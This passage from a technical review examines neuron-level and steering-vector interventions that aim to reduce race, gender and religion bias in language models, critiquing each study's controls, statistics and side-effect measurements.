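Hu and colleagues gave Llama 3.1 8B, Mistral 7B and Qwen2.5 7B sentences from clinical notes that contained only indirect cues to race, such as a patient's language or country. They asked each model whether the patient was White, Black or African American, or Asian. Llama labelled 395 of the 537 White patients Asian, which accounted for 95.6% of its 413 errors. Qwen made 36 errors, including 27 White patients labelled Asian. Mistral made 21, including 16 White patients labelled Black.

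They then applied sign-flipping to two groups of neurons: direct neurons, found from explicit mentions of race, and indirect neurons, found from mentions of language or country. The results below are for direct neurons, where sign-flipping corrected more labels in all three models.

| Factor | Llama | Qwen | Mistral |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | About 80% correct | 100% correct | 75% correct |
| 10 | About 80% correct | Less stable than at 5 | More patients labelled Asian |
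| 20 | Some invalid answers | 63% invalid answers | More patients labelled Asian |

The percentages cover only patients the model previously misclassified. They seem to refer to each model's most common error, in which case Qwen's 100% is 27 of 27 patients and Mistral's 75% is 12 of 16. With so few patients, Mistral's true rate could be from about 48% to 93%.

Changing the direct neurons eliminated the original wrong label in these cases at every strength. But an edit that only stops the model from writing "Asian" would do the same. All the patients in these cases were White, so the new label would be correct whenever the model then chose "White" over "Black". Hu and colleagues did not report results for patients whom the models had already classified correctly, so an edit that corrects the labels of 316 White patients could also mislabel every Asian patient without this test showing it.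 They also reported no comparison with changing random neurons.

The edit may well have mainly suppressed a word. The direct neurons are in the last four layers and promote words such as "Asian", so subtracting large multiples of their output vectors directly lowers the score of the wrong answer. Many of the indirect neurons promote words such as "Beijing" or "Vietnam", which were not among the options. Some of the invalid answers, such as "Yellow", an old racial label for Asian people, also fit this explanation. The model may still have inferred that the patient was Asian but been unable to produce the word.

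On White patients whom Llama labelled Asian, the indirect neurons for Asian patients had an average activation of +0.33, and the direct ones −0.59. Changing the indirect neurons had less effect, even though their activation was higher. Hu and colleagues suggest that other parts of the network compensate for these changes. But the direct neurons were, on average, already pushing away from "Asian" before the edit, so their normal activity can't have been the main cause of the errors, even though making them push harder corrected many labels.

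In Qwen, the direct neurons for Asian patients had strongly positive activations, but these did not distinguish errors from correct answers. Their average activation was 5.85 on White patients labelled Asian, 6.04 on White patients labelled correctly and 3.86 on Asian patients labelled correctly. Mistral's direct neurons for Black patients were also more active on White patients than on Black patients labelled correctly.

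These differences also mean that the same factor changes activations by different amounts in each model. At factor 5, the average change was at least 35 for Qwen's direct neurons, but it could have been as small as 2.4 for Llama's. Hu and colleagues conclude that editing a small set of neurons can't fully control biased behaviour.

### Feminine, masculine and gender-neutral neurons

*Neuron-Level Interventions for Gendered and Gender-Neutral Generation in Language Models* (You, Nikeghbal and Diesner, 2026) looked for neurons specific to feminine, masculine or gender-neutral language in Llama 3.1 8B Instruct and Qwen2.5 7B. One dataset had 25,800 sentences written by GPT-4o, each with one gendered or neutral noun and at least one matching pronoun. The other had 4,176 sentences, including neutral versions of existing gendered sentences.

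The selector scored each neuron by comparing its activity on one category with its activity on the other two. The score combined the standardised difference in average activation, the relative difference in averages, and the difference in how often the neuron's activation was positive. A neuron counted as feminine only if its score was highest for feminine text and it passed several thresholds.

To test the neurons, the researchers asked the model to rewrite sentences in, for example, feminine form. They ran it once normally and once with the masculine and neutral neurons switched off, then counted the feminine, masculine and neutral words in the replies. If the intervention worked as intended, the share of feminine words would stay the same or rise, and the other two shares would fall.

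The changes were tiny. Across the 12 combinations of model, dataset and target gender, the target gender's share of words changed by −0.31 to +0.89 percentage points, averaging +0.19. For Qwen's feminine rewrites on the smaller dataset, the share rose by 0.07 points. That dataset's test set has 417 sentences of about 12 words each, or roughly 5,000 words. If the rewrites were about as long, the model produced three or four more feminine words across the whole test set.

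You and colleagues consider the method precise because it changes the other genders' words less than two older methods do. But a method that did nothing would also score well on this measure. On gender-neutral rewrites of the smaller dataset, for example, masking left all three of Llama's shares unchanged to two decimal places. The older methods had larger effects, often but not always in the wrong direction. When Qwen rewrote the larger dataset in gender-neutral form, neurons chosen by LAPE raised the share of neutral words by 5.81 points, compared with 0.22 for the new method. The share of feminine words also rose, but only by 0.06 points.

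The effect also depends on the choice of thresholds. On the smaller dataset, changing one threshold at a time gave effects on feminine words ranging from −0.22 to +0.08 points, with no clear pattern. The results for the default thresholds match those in the main experiment exactly, so the researchers seem to have checked the thresholds on the same test sentences. They did not report switching off random neurons, which would show how much these numbers vary by chance.

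Human ratings were more favourable. Two annotators judged about 200 outputs from each condition without knowing which came from the altered model. They found the target gender correct in 85% and 87% of normal outputs, and in 99% and 94% of outputs with masking. One annotator found that outputs preserved the meaning slightly more often with masking, while the other found that they did so less often, in 86% of cases rather than 93%.

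These ratings are hard to reconcile with the word counts. In the larger dataset, about two words in 20 show the gender. Getting the gender right in another 10% of sentences should therefore raise the target's share of words by about one percentage point, five times the average change. The rated outputs may have come from the settings where masking worked best.

### Fairness Pruning

In Fairness Pruning, Martra and colleagues ranked neurons by how much their activations changed when a prompt mentioned a different group, then set the weights of the top 1 to 40 neurons to zero. They measured the effect with BBQ, a set of multiple-choice questions about people from different groups. The ambiguous questions don't give enough information to choose a person, so the right answer is that one can't tell. The disambiguated questions include that information. A positive bias score means the model's answers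 fit the stereotype more often than they contradict it.

The table shows the scores on questions about religion after the researchers removed neurons selected for religion.

| Model | Neurons zeroed | Bias, ambiguous | Bias, disambiguated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 0 | 5.33% | 3.74% |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 1 | 5.00% | 4.76% |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 5 | 3.67% | 4.63% |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 40 | 6.67% | 6.62% |
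| Llama 3.2 3B | 0 | 6.00% | 3.84% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 5 | 6.67% | 4.00% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 20 | 1.50% | −1.67% |

In the smaller model, zeroing five neurons reduced bias on one kind of question and increased it on the other, while zeroing 40 increased bias on both. In the larger model, zeroing 20 neurons reversed the sign of the bias score on the second kind of question. Martra and colleagues regard this reversal as their most direct evidence that the neurons matter.

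However, a few changed answers could produce these differences. On ambiguous questions, the score is the number of stereotyped answers minus the number of opposite ones, divided by the number of questions. BBQ has 600 ambiguous questions on religion, so a fall from 6.00% to 1.50% means the surplus of stereotyped answers fell from 36 to 9. About 14 answers changing from stereotyped to opposite would be enough to cause this. The smaller model's fall from 5.33% to 3.67% would require only five such changes.

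Some effects also weren't specific to the attribute the neurons were selected for. In Salamandra 2B, zeroing five neurons selected for age moved the Spanish score for religion on ambiguous questions from −9.72% to −14.81%. The researchers did not report random controls, so it's unclear whether the neurons selected for religion influence the religion score more than other neurons in the same layers do.

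The same edit could also improve one reply and worsen another. After the researchers zeroed five race neurons in Llama 3.2 1B, a police officer approaching a Black man in one of the model's stories threatened to search him instead of shooting him. In another story, the neighbours had only been wrong about a Latino family's origins before the edit, but afterwards they "started to hate them".

Martra and colleagues attribute the mixed results to their selector, which ignores the direction of each neuron's response. If one selected neuron raises bias by 3 and two others lower it by 2 each, zeroing all three raises bias by 1, while zeroing only the first lowers it by 3. They contrast their results with earlier work on BERT models, which used integrated gradients to find one to three neurons per stereotype and consistently made the stereotyped answer less likely by zeroing them.

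They propose recording the sign of the activation difference in future, but this would only partly help. A neuron that is more active for Muslims may promote or suppress the stereotype, depending on its output vector and on what later layers do with it. An attribution score for the stereotyped answer would account for this.

Another reason for caution comes from Llama 3.2 1B. Its top-ranked neuron for religion scored 32% higher than the next one, yet zeroing it changed the overall bias scores by only about 0.1 points and left five of nine sample replies identical. Martra and colleagues believe that other neurons compensated for its absence, but the neuron may also respond strongly to religion while having little effect on the answers.

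### Strengthening neurons that recognise bias

In *Knowing Bias, Doing Better*, Pan, Raj and colleagues (2026) tried to strengthen a model's knowledge of what counts as bias rather than suppress its biased responses. Their method, KnowBias, starts from 45 yes-or-no questions, such as whether believing that one race is better at solving problems is a form of racial bias. For each question, it uses integrated gradients to estimate how much every neuron contributes to the expected answer. It selects the neurons that score at least 10% of the maximum on enough questions, then multiplies their values whenever the model runs. These values come from the gate projection, so they are not quite the full neuron activations.

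The researchers doubled the activations of 384 neurons in Llama 3.2 3B and 138 in Llama 3.1 8B, and multiplied those of 723 neurons in Qwen3 4B by 3.5. For Llama 3.2 3B, they also tested 384 randomly chosen neurons. The table shows some of the results. The best score is 1 on StereoSet, where the model compares possible next sentences, and 0.5 on CrowS-Pairs, where it compares stereotyped and less stereotyped sentences.

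| Benchmark | Attribute | No change | Random neurons | KnowBias |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| StereoSet | Gender | 0.700 | 0.711 | 0.859 |
| StereoSet | Race | 0.749 | 0.760 | 0.808 |
| StereoSet | Religion | 0.620 | 0.676 | 0.720 |
| CrowS-Pairs | Gender | 0.792 | 0.844 | 0.667 |
| CrowS-Pairs | Race | 0.778 | 0.783 | 0.632 |
| CrowS-Pairs | Religion | 0.740 | 0.739 | 0.652 |

Changing the selected neurons worked better than changing random ones in every row, which is much better evidence than a comparison with the unaltered model alone. Changing random neurons still produced more than half of the improvement on StereoSet's religion examples, but there are only 78 of these. As far as Pan and colleagues describe the comparison, the random neurons matched the selected ones only in number, not in layer or size of shift.

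Results in the other models were less consistent. In Llama 3.1 8B, the CrowS-Pairs score for religion rose from 0.573 to 0.621, further from 0.5. In Qwen, the StereoSet score in the same setting as the table fell from 0.744 to 0.721 for race and from 0.745 to 0.711 for religion. Across the three models, KnowBias still had the best average rank of the eight methods compared.

A model can score better on a bias benchmark while becoming more likely to produce an offensive sentence. StereoSet gives higher scores to models that choose stereotyped and anti-stereotyped sentences equally often and avoid irrelevant ones. In one example about an Eritrean man, the model initially gave a probability of 84% to the sentence in which he takes food to a homeless shelter and 11% to the one in which he looks for a car to steal. After the change, both had a probability of about 50%. Pan and colleagues present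 this as successful debiasing, although it made the sentence about stealing more than four times as likely.

All three examples in the paper end close to an even split, although the irrelevant sentence becomes less likely each time. The intervention may have made the model assign more similar probabilities to plausible sentences in general. One could test this with sentence pairs that differ in plausibility but have nothing to do with social groups.

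It is also uncertain whether the neurons encode knowledge of bias. The selector picks neurons that help the model answer "Yes" or "No", and some may do so for any question. Neurons selected in the same way from questions about unrelated topics, such as cars and fuel, would be a more demanding control than random ones. Neurons selected for one attribute also help with others. On StereoSet, race neurons raised the gender score to 0.855, and gender neurons raised it to 0.840. Pan and colleagues attribute this to shared knowledge of bias, but a general effect on how the model compares sentences could produce the same pattern.

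BBQ's disambiguated scores need checking before anyone relies on them. A model that answered every question correctly would score 0, because half of the correct answers in BBQ fit the stereotype, but Qwen's score had a magnitude of 0.95 before any intervention.

### A neuron for guarded replies

Chawla and Dhiman changed a single neuron in Qwen3.5-4B, neuron 7515 in layer 9. They wanted a character called Sam to sound guarded but still interested when texting a friend. They first tried four published recipes for steering single neurons, but none produced this style. The "Partner" recipe, for example, made the character use words such as "partner" without changing how it treated the other person.

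They found neuron 7515 with their eight pairs of guarded and eager replies, and chose a dose using separate trials. The final test used nine prompts with three replies each. Three language models rated how distant each reply was, on a scale from 1 (fully engaged) to 5 (noncommittal), without being told which replies came from the altered model. Their average ratings were 1.1 to 1.2 without any change, 2.6 to 3.0 with the neuron at a dose of 0.3, and 3.1 to 3.3 at 0.4.

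The researchers also gave three random neurons from the same layer a dose of 0.3, which moved the stream as far as the selected neuron did. This also raised distance, with average ratings between 1.2 and 2.0. Depending on the rater, the most effective random neuron had about 40% to 50% of the selected neuron's effect. A substantial part of the change may therefore come from disturbing layer 9, regardless of which neuron is used. Three random neurons are also too few to show how unusual the selected one is.

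The conversations provide stronger evidence. The researchers switched the dose between +0.3, −0.3 and zero from one reply to the next. Across 24 planned mood changes, the ratings moved in the intended direction 18 to 21 times and in the opposite direction once or twice. Changing a random neuron on the same schedules moved them in the intended direction 7 to 9 times and in the opposite direction 7 to 12 times. The effect depended on the sign of the dose, a pattern that general disruption would not produce.

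The negative dose mostly returned the character to normal. With it, the average distance on warm turns was 1.4 to 1.6, compared with 1.5 to 1.7 when activations were left unchanged. Sam was already so eager that the scale left little room for improvement.

Chawla and Dhiman's human evidence is limited to records from one reviewer, who saw no difference between the replies in many pairs but usually chose the expected one when they did. Even with a positive dose, the character sometimes remained enthusiastic, and answered news of a friend's job with "OMG that's insane".

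The method adds a constant, so these results don't show that neuron 7515 normally regulates distance. Zeroing the neuron, or copying in its activations from guarded replies, would test that better.

### What the interventions share and what they measured

| Study | Operation | Neurons changed | Random control | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hu and colleagues | Sign-flipping | Up to 20 per group | None reported | A race label |
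| You and colleagues | Switching off | All those found for two genders | None reported | Pronouns and other gendered words |
| Martra and colleagues | Zeroing weights | 1 to 40 | None reported | A benchmark score |
| Pan and colleagues | Scaling by 2 or 3.5 | 138 to 723 | One model | Benchmark scores |
| Chawla and Dhiman | Adding a constant | 1 | Three neurons | Ratings of tone |

Flipping the sign of activations, scaling them and adding to them, which all push activations beyond their original values, produced the clearest changes. This agrees with the 2021 comparison, although the studies also differ in their models, how they selected neurons and the outcomes they measured.

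Changing activations also seems to work better when the neurons act directly on the words that the test counts. The direct race neurons promote the name of the wrong answer, and the capital-city neuron that Arora and colleagues scaled helps the model produce the names of capitals. Such neurons can change an answer without changing what the model inferred about the person.

None of the five studies measured a real decision about a person. The race study comes closest in subject because it used clinical notes, but the models had to guess race from cues such as language, which a doctor would have little reason to do. Hu and colleagues did not test whether the same neurons affect diagnoses or treatment. Changes to pronouns or benchmark scores are even further from a decision such as who gets a job interview. The study of guarded replies did not involve a sensitive attribute.

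A more relevant test would use pairs of medical cases or job applications that differ only in the attribute. The investigator would count how often the model's recommendation differs within a pair, change the selected neurons and count again, then repeat the test with random neurons. Some of the medical cases should make the attribute clinically relevant, such as a patient's age when choosing a dose, because an edit that removes those differences in recommendation would do harm.

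## Measuring what else changes

An edit that makes a model's job advice fairer may also make its medical advice worse, because the same neurons can affect both. The size of such side effects depends on which neurons the investigator changes and by how much.

### How one edit affects two tasks

Suppose a model discourages women from applying for senior jobs. It also answers medical questions, including whether a haemoglobin level of 12.5 g/dL is too low. The right answer depends on sex, because the usual cut-off for anaemia is 13 for men and 12 for women who aren't pregnant.

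Let $m_1$ be the extra discouragement that women receive, and $m_2$ the margin by which the model prefers the right medical answer, both in logits. If an edit changes the activation of each neuron $j$ by a small amount $\Delta a_j$, outcome $k$ changes by about

$$\Delta m_k \approx \sum_j \frac{\partial m_k}{\partial a_j}\,\Delta a_j$$

This is the approximation behind attribution patching, applied both to the outcome the investigator meant to change and to others. The table gives invented gradients for three neurons.

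| Neuron | Gradient for discouragement | Gradient for the medical margin |
|---|---|---|
| P | 0.5 | 0.4 |
| Q | 0.3 | 0.02 |
| R | 0.5 | −0.4 |

Lowering P's activation by 1.2 reduces the discouragement by 0.6 but also reduces the medical margin by 0.48. Lowering Q's activation by 2 reduces the discouragement just as much and the medical margin by only 0.04. Lowering P and R by 0.6 each also reduces the discouragement by 0.6, and it leaves the medical margin unchanged because their effects on it cancel. An investigator who ranks neurons only by their effect on job advice would put P above Q and miss that lowering Q changes the medical margin much less.

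The formula is reliable only for small changes, and later layers may compensate for large ones, so the investigator still has to measure the side effects.

### What to measure

| Outcome | Possible test |
|---|---|
| Fluency | Perplexity and repetition in the replies |
| General ability | Benchmarks of knowledge, reasoning and following instructions |
| Legitimate uses of the attribute | Questions whose right answer depends on it |
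| Other groups | The same decisions for users whom the edit did not target |
| Unrelated behaviours | Ratings of tone, length, caution and refusals |

Perplexity alone can miss a loss of fluency. If the original model scores the edited model's replies, gibberish gets a high perplexity, but a reply that repeats one phrase gets a low one because it is easy to predict. *Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering* (Ong, Sim and colleagues, 2026) therefore let perplexity rise by at most 20% and also set a minimum for a measure of how much of the text was unique.

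Benchmarks of general ability can miss the loss of a legitimate use. If 1% of the questions depend on the patient's sex, and accuracy on them falls from 90% to 60%, overall accuracy falls by only 0.3 percentage points. The investigator should test these questions separately, asking each one about a man and about a woman. After a successful edit, the answers about haemoglobin should still differ between the two, but the job advice should be the same.

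A smaller gap between groups can also be misleading, because the gap closes if the model starts to discourage men as much as women. Researchers should report the results for each group as well as the difference, and include groups that the edit did not target. In Salamandra 2B, for example, zeroing neurons selected for age changed the score for religion.

Small tests can't rule out damage. Suppose a model answers 90 of 100 medical questions correctly before an edit and 86 afterwards, with seven answers going from right to wrong and three from wrong to right. The 95% confidence interval for the change in accuracy runs from a drop of about 10 percentage points to a gain of about 2, so the drop isn't statistically significant, but the edit may still have done serious harm.

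### Choosing a factor for every neuron

*CANS* (Wu, Xie and colleagues, 2026) weighs each neuron's effect on the target behaviour against the damage from changing it. The method multiplies the activation of every MLP neuron by its own factor $\alpha_j$, where a factor of 1 leaves the neuron unchanged.

To measure the target effect, they collect the model's own replies and mark the words that express the behaviour, such as "not ethical" in a refusal. They average the log-probability of these words, reversing the sign for behaviour they want to suppress. The gradient of this measure with respect to $\alpha_j$, written $g_j$, is the neuron's activation times the gradient with respect to that activation, summed over tokens. This is the attribution score with zero as the counterfactual activation.

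To measure damage, they compare the original and edited models' predictions on general text, using the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. It is zero when the predictions are identical and positive otherwise, so it has no first-order term at the original model. For small changes, and ignoring interactions between neurons, it is approximately

$$\mathrm{KL} \approx \frac{1}{2}\sum_j F_j\,(\alpha_j - 1)^2$$

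where $F_j$ measures how sensitive the model's predictions on general text are to $\alpha_j$. It is the average squared gradient of the log-probability of text that the original model generated.

The best edit has the largest target effect, $\sum_j g_j(\alpha_j - 1)$, for a damage budget $\epsilon$. At this optimum, a little extra damage must buy the same extra effect whichever neuron it is spent on, which gives

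$$\alpha_j = 1 + c\,\frac{g_j}{F_j + \lambda}, \qquad c = \sqrt{\frac{2\epsilon}{\sum_k g_k^2/(F_k+\lambda)}}$$

The constant $\lambda$ prevents huge changes to neurons with a tiny $F_j$.

For example, suppose one neuron has $g = 0.6$ and $F + \lambda = 3$, and another has $g = 0.3$ and $F + \lambda = 0.5$. With a budget of 0.0375, $c$ is 0.5 and the factors are 1.1 and 1.3. The second neuron changes more, although its effect on the target is half as strong. Together, the two changes raise the target measure by 0.15, while using the whole budget on the first neuron would raise it by only 0.095.

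Wu and colleagues limited the factors to between 0.25 and 1.75 for two of their three target behaviours because the formula sometimes gave extreme values. They also checked the approximations by halving the activations of 8,000 neurons at a time. Nearly all the predicted changes in target effect and KL divergence were within 20% of the measured ones.

The table shows how often two models complied with harmful requests or gave false answers, with each steering method at its strongest setting. Ability is the average score on tests of knowledge, reasoning and following instructions.

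| Method | Llama 3 8B Instruct: harmful replies | Ability | Llama 3.1 8B Instruct: false answers | Ability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No change | 14.00% | 68.87 | 17.75% | 73.07 |
| Fine-tuning | 2.75% | 65.07 | 12.00% | 71.53 |
| Adding a direction | 14.75% | 60.23 | 14.75% | 70.57 |
| AUROC scaling (Suau and colleagues) | 0.00% | 12.25 | 17.00% | 72.54 |
| Hallucination neurons (Gao and colleagues) | 8.25% | 63.64 | 0.25% | 55.65 |
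| Equal scaling of neurons with the largest gradients | 1.25% | 60.31 | 3.25% | 68.77 |
| CANS | 1.00% | 65.31 | 0.75% | 73.01 |

AUROC scaling eliminated harmful replies in Llama 3, but the model's ability score fell to 12.25, so it could do very little. CANS did better than fine-tuning on both measures in both models. The comparison favours CANS, however, because Wu and colleagues stopped fine-tuning once the model fell below CANS in ability or beat it on the target behaviour. In Llama 3, fine-tuning left ability only 0.24 points lower than CANS did, and more training might have reduced harmful replies further.

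Comparing methods at their strongest settings can also exaggerate differences. In Qwen3 4B, equal scaling reduced harmful replies from 15.50% to 1.50% and lowered ability by 2.93 points, while CANS reduced them to 1.75% and lowered ability by 1.11 points. At the next weaker setting, equal scaling left 2.25% of replies harmful and lowered ability by 1.00 point. The difference between 2.25% and 1.75% is two requests out of 400, so CANS has no clear advantage over equal scaling at that setting.

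The model may give fewer false answers partly because it answers less often. Wu and colleagues counted "I don't know" among the true answers that their method promotes, and a model that always gave this reply would have almost no false answers. The three ability tests might not reveal this change, and they would not show whether the model also refused harmless requests.

For sensitive attributes, the damage estimate depends heavily on which general texts are used to compute it. Suppose a neuron has a squared gradient of 4 on medical questions about women and 0 elsewhere, and these questions make up one in 1,000 of the texts. Its $F_j$ is 0.004. A neuron with a squared gradient of 0.1 on every text has an $F_j$ of 0.1, so the method estimates that changing it would do 25 times as much damage as changing the medical neuron. Including more of these medical questions would better protect the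 model's answers to them. Wu and colleagues say that their damage measure doesn't guarantee fairness.

### Can the damage be contained?

The best evidence that damage can stay within one area comes from unusually large open-weight models. *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models* (Han, Andreas and colleagues, 2026) tested six models with 24 to 123 billion parameters on 46 tasks in language, formal reasoning, physical reasoning and social reasoning. Each task used pairs of prompts with different right answers, such as "132 − 129 =" and "130 − 129 =".

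For each task, they used attribution patching to select the top 0.1% of the neurons that supported the right answer, or 1,311 to 2,523 neurons per model. They then ran the model on a different task and replaced these neurons' activations with those from the other prompt in the pair. Accuracy fell by an average of 25.9 percentage points when the two tasks belonged to the same domain and 2.5 points when they did not.

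| Domain of the selected neurons | Drop on other tasks in the domain | Drop on tasks in other domains |
|---|---|---|
| Language | 20.4 points | 0.5 points |
| Formal reasoning | 32.0 points | 3.0 points |
| Physical reasoning | 16.0 points | 4.1 points |
| Social reasoning | 7.9 points | 2.0 points |

Both columns come from changing the same neurons, which gives the comparison a good built-in control. But replacing activations with those from a nearly identical prompt preserves whatever the two prompts share, so it could miss damage to fluency. Han and colleagues partly addressed this by using zero and mean activations instead in Qwen2.5 32B, and found the same pattern.

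The difference for social reasoning, the domain closest to judgements about people, was not statistically significant. Changing more neurons also did more damage outside the targeted domain. In Qwen2.5 32B, raising the share of neurons changed from 0.05% to 5% increased the drop in other domains from 1.2 to 16.6 points and the drop within the targeted domain from 15.0 to 43.0.

These results are less reassuring for sensitive attributes, because legitimate and unwanted uses of an attribute probably depend on many of the same neurons. One of the language tasks requires the model to choose "herself" after "Katherine" and "himself" after "Thomas". An edit that removed gender information to make job advice fairer could cause the model to fail this task, even if it did not affect arithmetic.

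Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *LANCET*, argue that side effects are unavoidable when an edit changes shared neurons. They consider two goals: factuality, which means agreeing with established facts, and faithfulness, which means staying consistent with the given context. Each has a loss, and $g_{\text{fact}}$ and $g_{\text{faith}}$ are the gradients of these losses with respect to a layer's activations. Their argument begins with the assumption that, on average over the data,

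$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_j g_{\text{fact},j}\; g_{\text{faith},j}\Big] \neq 0$$

If every neuron affected at most one of the two losses, each product would be zero and so would the sum. At least one neuron must therefore affect both. Changing that neuron to improve factuality also changes the faithfulness loss, by the first-order formula.

The algebra is correct, but it supports a much weaker conclusion. Wang and colleagues assume, without measuring it, that the average is not zero. Even if they are right, a single shared neuron among the thousands in a layer would satisfy the condition, and an edit could leave that neuron unchanged. A non-zero effect may also be tiny or an improvement. If the sum is positive, a small step down the gradient of the factuality loss also lowers the faithfulness loss. When an edit changes several neurons, their side effects can cancel, as with P and R.

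Cancelling side effects across many prompts is much harder, because the gradients differ from one prompt to the next. Some side effects may well be unavoidable in practice, but the argument doesn't establish how large they are. Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) found in *Minimizing Collateral Damage in Activation Steering* that, for steering directions, edits that move the activations equally far towards the target can do different amounts of damage.

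*LANCET* also shows that the trade-off can be avoided. In Llama 2 7B Chat, an existing method, TruthX, raised the factuality score from 57.6 to 63.6 but reduced the faithfulness score from 17.4 to 5.8. Wang and colleagues' method, which weakens selected neurons by different amounts, raised factuality to 67.8 and faithfulness to 27.6. Another existing method, ITI, slightly improved both scores in DeepSeek LLM 7B. The gain in faithfulness from Wang and colleagues' method may not extend to other tests, because they measured it on PDTB, the same benchmark they used to decide which neurons to protect.

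### Side effects across 67 behaviours

An investigator can find unanticipated side effects by measuring many behaviours after every edit. Ong and colleagues did this in Gemma 3 4B, Gemma 3 12B and Qwen2.5 7B. They added steering directions to the residual stream rather than editing neurons, so their figures don't measure how often neuron edits have side effects.

Their list of 67 behaviours includes conciseness, empathy and detecting harmful intent. They found directions that reliably changed 47 to 52 of these, depending on the model. They applied each direction at five strengths to up to 96 prompts and generated four replies per prompt at each strength. Another language model rated every reply on all 67 behaviours. For each pair of behaviours, they fitted a line to the ratings. The slope measures how much steering the first behaviour changes the second, and the slopes form a cross-effect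 matrix.

Between 33% and 50% of the pairs showed a significant side effect. The median significant effect was 0.20 to 0.25 points, mostly on a scale from 1 to 4. In a small control test, random directions changed the ratings by only about 0.007. The ratings call for some caution, because when one of the researchers rated replies for 15 of the behaviours without seeing the model's scores, agreement reached their target for only four.

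About 64% of the variation in the matrix followed a single pattern, in which replies became either more elaborate or more terse. An edit meant to remove bias could have the same effect, and shorter replies might contain fewer biased statements because they contain fewer statements overall. It makes sense to check reply length before crediting an edit with reducing bias.

Side effects were often asymmetric. In Gemma 3 4B, steering towards thoroughness made the model disclose uncertainty more, while steering towards disclosing uncertainty made it less thorough. The first-order formula allows this because the effect of steering towards behaviour A on behaviour B depends on A's direction and B's gradient, while the reverse effect depends on B's direction and A's gradient. Among pairs with significant effects both ways, the two effects had opposite signs in 18% to 26% of cases. The similarity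 between two directions is the same in either order, so it can't predict these cases. It explained at most 23% of the variation in side effects.

The same design would work for neurons. Each row would be an edit, such as zeroing the gender neurons, and each column an outcome, such as job advice for women, medical advice for women or job advice for older users. The matrix should also include several rows for matched random neurons.

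### Choosing and reporting a strength

Effect and damage usually increase together, but not at the same rate. In the CANS approximation, doubling the target effect requires four times the damage budget. Wu and colleagues measured a similar pattern when they reduced the activations of 68 hallucination neurons in Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, which they selected using Gao and colleagues' method.

| Activation multiplied by | False answers | Ability | Ability lost per point of false answers removed in this step |
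|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 17.75% | 73.07 | |
| 0.75 | 12.00% | 71.46 | 0.28 |
| 0.5 | 6.75% | 68.35 | 0.59 |
| 0.25 | 3.25% | 64.69 | 1.05 |
| 0 | 0.25% | 55.65 | 3.01 |

For each point of reduction in false answers, the last step reduced ability about 11 times as much as the first. The neurons would look useless for control if we reported only the last row, and like an almost complete solution if we reported only the drop in false answers.

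An investigator should therefore set limits on damage before running the test, with separate limits for general ability, legitimate uses and each group of users. If the limit were a loss of two points of ability, the right choice in this table would be a strength of 0.75. As in the causal tests, the investigator should use different prompts to choose the strength and to measure its effects.

Investigators should report the results at every strength tested, for both the selected neurons and random ones, because a slope like those in the cross-effect matrix can hide a sudden collapse at high strength. They should also count invalid answers separately, since the race-cue study found that these can replace wrong labels when the change is too strong. Investigators should compare methods at strengths that produce equal effect or equal damage. If no strength stays within all the limits, they should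 look for a different set of neurons rather than relax the limits after seeing the results.

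## Comparing neurons with directions, learned features and prompts

If researchers can't find neurons that change a behaviour without too much damage, they can instead shift the residual stream along a direction, adjust a feature learned by a sparse autoencoder (SAE), or put an instruction in the prompt. Directions matter most here because much of what researchers know about how models represent their users comes from work on directions.

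### A neuron edit as a special case

Computing a direction requires the same kind of contrast pairs as ranking neurons. For each of $N$ pairs, the investigator records the residual stream $h$ at one layer and token, for the text with the attribute, $x_i^+$, and the text without it, $x_i^-$. The direction is the average difference:

$$d = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\big(h(x_i^+) - h(x_i^-)\big)$$

While the model runs, a program adds a multiple of $d$ to the stream at that layer. The formula for changing a neuron's activation from $a_j$ to $b$ has the same form:

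$$h \leftarrow h + \alpha d \qquad\qquad h \leftarrow h + (b - a_j)\,v_j$$

Contrastive activation addition (CAA) can move the residual stream in any direction $d$, while changing a neuron's activation can move it only along that neuron's output vector $v_j$.

How well one neuron can replace a direction depends on the angle between $v_j$ and $d$. Suppose their cosine similarity is 0.1, which is higher than the best match expected by chance in the last four layers of Llama 3.1 8B (about 0.07). To move the stream one unit along $d$, the neuron has to move it 10 units in total, which also moves it about 9.95 units perpendicular to $d$. With 100 such neurons, whose components perpendicular to $d$ are also perpendicular to each other, each neuron needs to move the stream only 0.1 units. Together they move it one unit along $d$ and about one unit perpendicular to it. The perpendicular movement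 may be harmless if later layers don't respond to it, but it is a reason to expect more side effects from one large neuron edit than from many small ones.

Scaling a neuron's activation is more selective than adding the direction $d$ at every token. Scaling hardly affects texts on which the neuron is nearly inactive, while adding $d$ shifts the residual stream on every text.

Descriptions in terms of neurons and directions are compatible, because many neurons together can produce a direction. Each layer of Llama 3.1 8B has 14,336 neurons that write into a stream of 4,096 dimensions. Unless their output vectors are unusually restricted, infinitely many combinations of neuron changes produce the same shift. An investigator therefore can't infer from a successful direction which neurons the model uses.

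### Directions for the user's attributes

*Designing a Dashboard* (2024), a study of Llama 2 Chat 13B, started from the idea of showing people what a chatbot has inferred about them. The researchers trained linear probes to read the model's "user model", its internal representation of the person it is talking to, and other probes to change that representation.

In *What Kind of User Are You?*, Chen, Wu and colleagues (2025), largely the same team, then tested whether such representations affect replies. They had ChatGPT and Llama play users of different ages, genders, education levels and socioeconomic statuses, and trained probes on the residual streams of several open-weight chatbots as they processed the conversations. Without further training, the probes identified the self-reported gender of real Reddit users from their comments with 89.5% accuracy. This is a valuable check because role-played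 users are likely to be stereotypical, although people may reveal more about themselves on Reddit than in a request to a chatbot.

Their causal mediation analysis examines two links. They used the probes to measure the link from the user's attribute to the internal representation, and they tested the link from the representation to the reply by moving the stream along a probe's weight vector. Over 120 requests, moving the stream had the same kind of effect as stating the attribute in the prompt. For example, the model suggested more expensive items as they gradually raised the represented socioeconomic status.

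Both links can exist even if the attribute doesn't normally influence replies through them. A large enough shift along a direction may change replies even if the model ordinarily relies on something else, just as flipping a neuron's sign can. An investigator could test the whole path by stating the attribute while holding the residual stream's position along the direction fixed. If the reply still changed, the attribute must affect it by another route.

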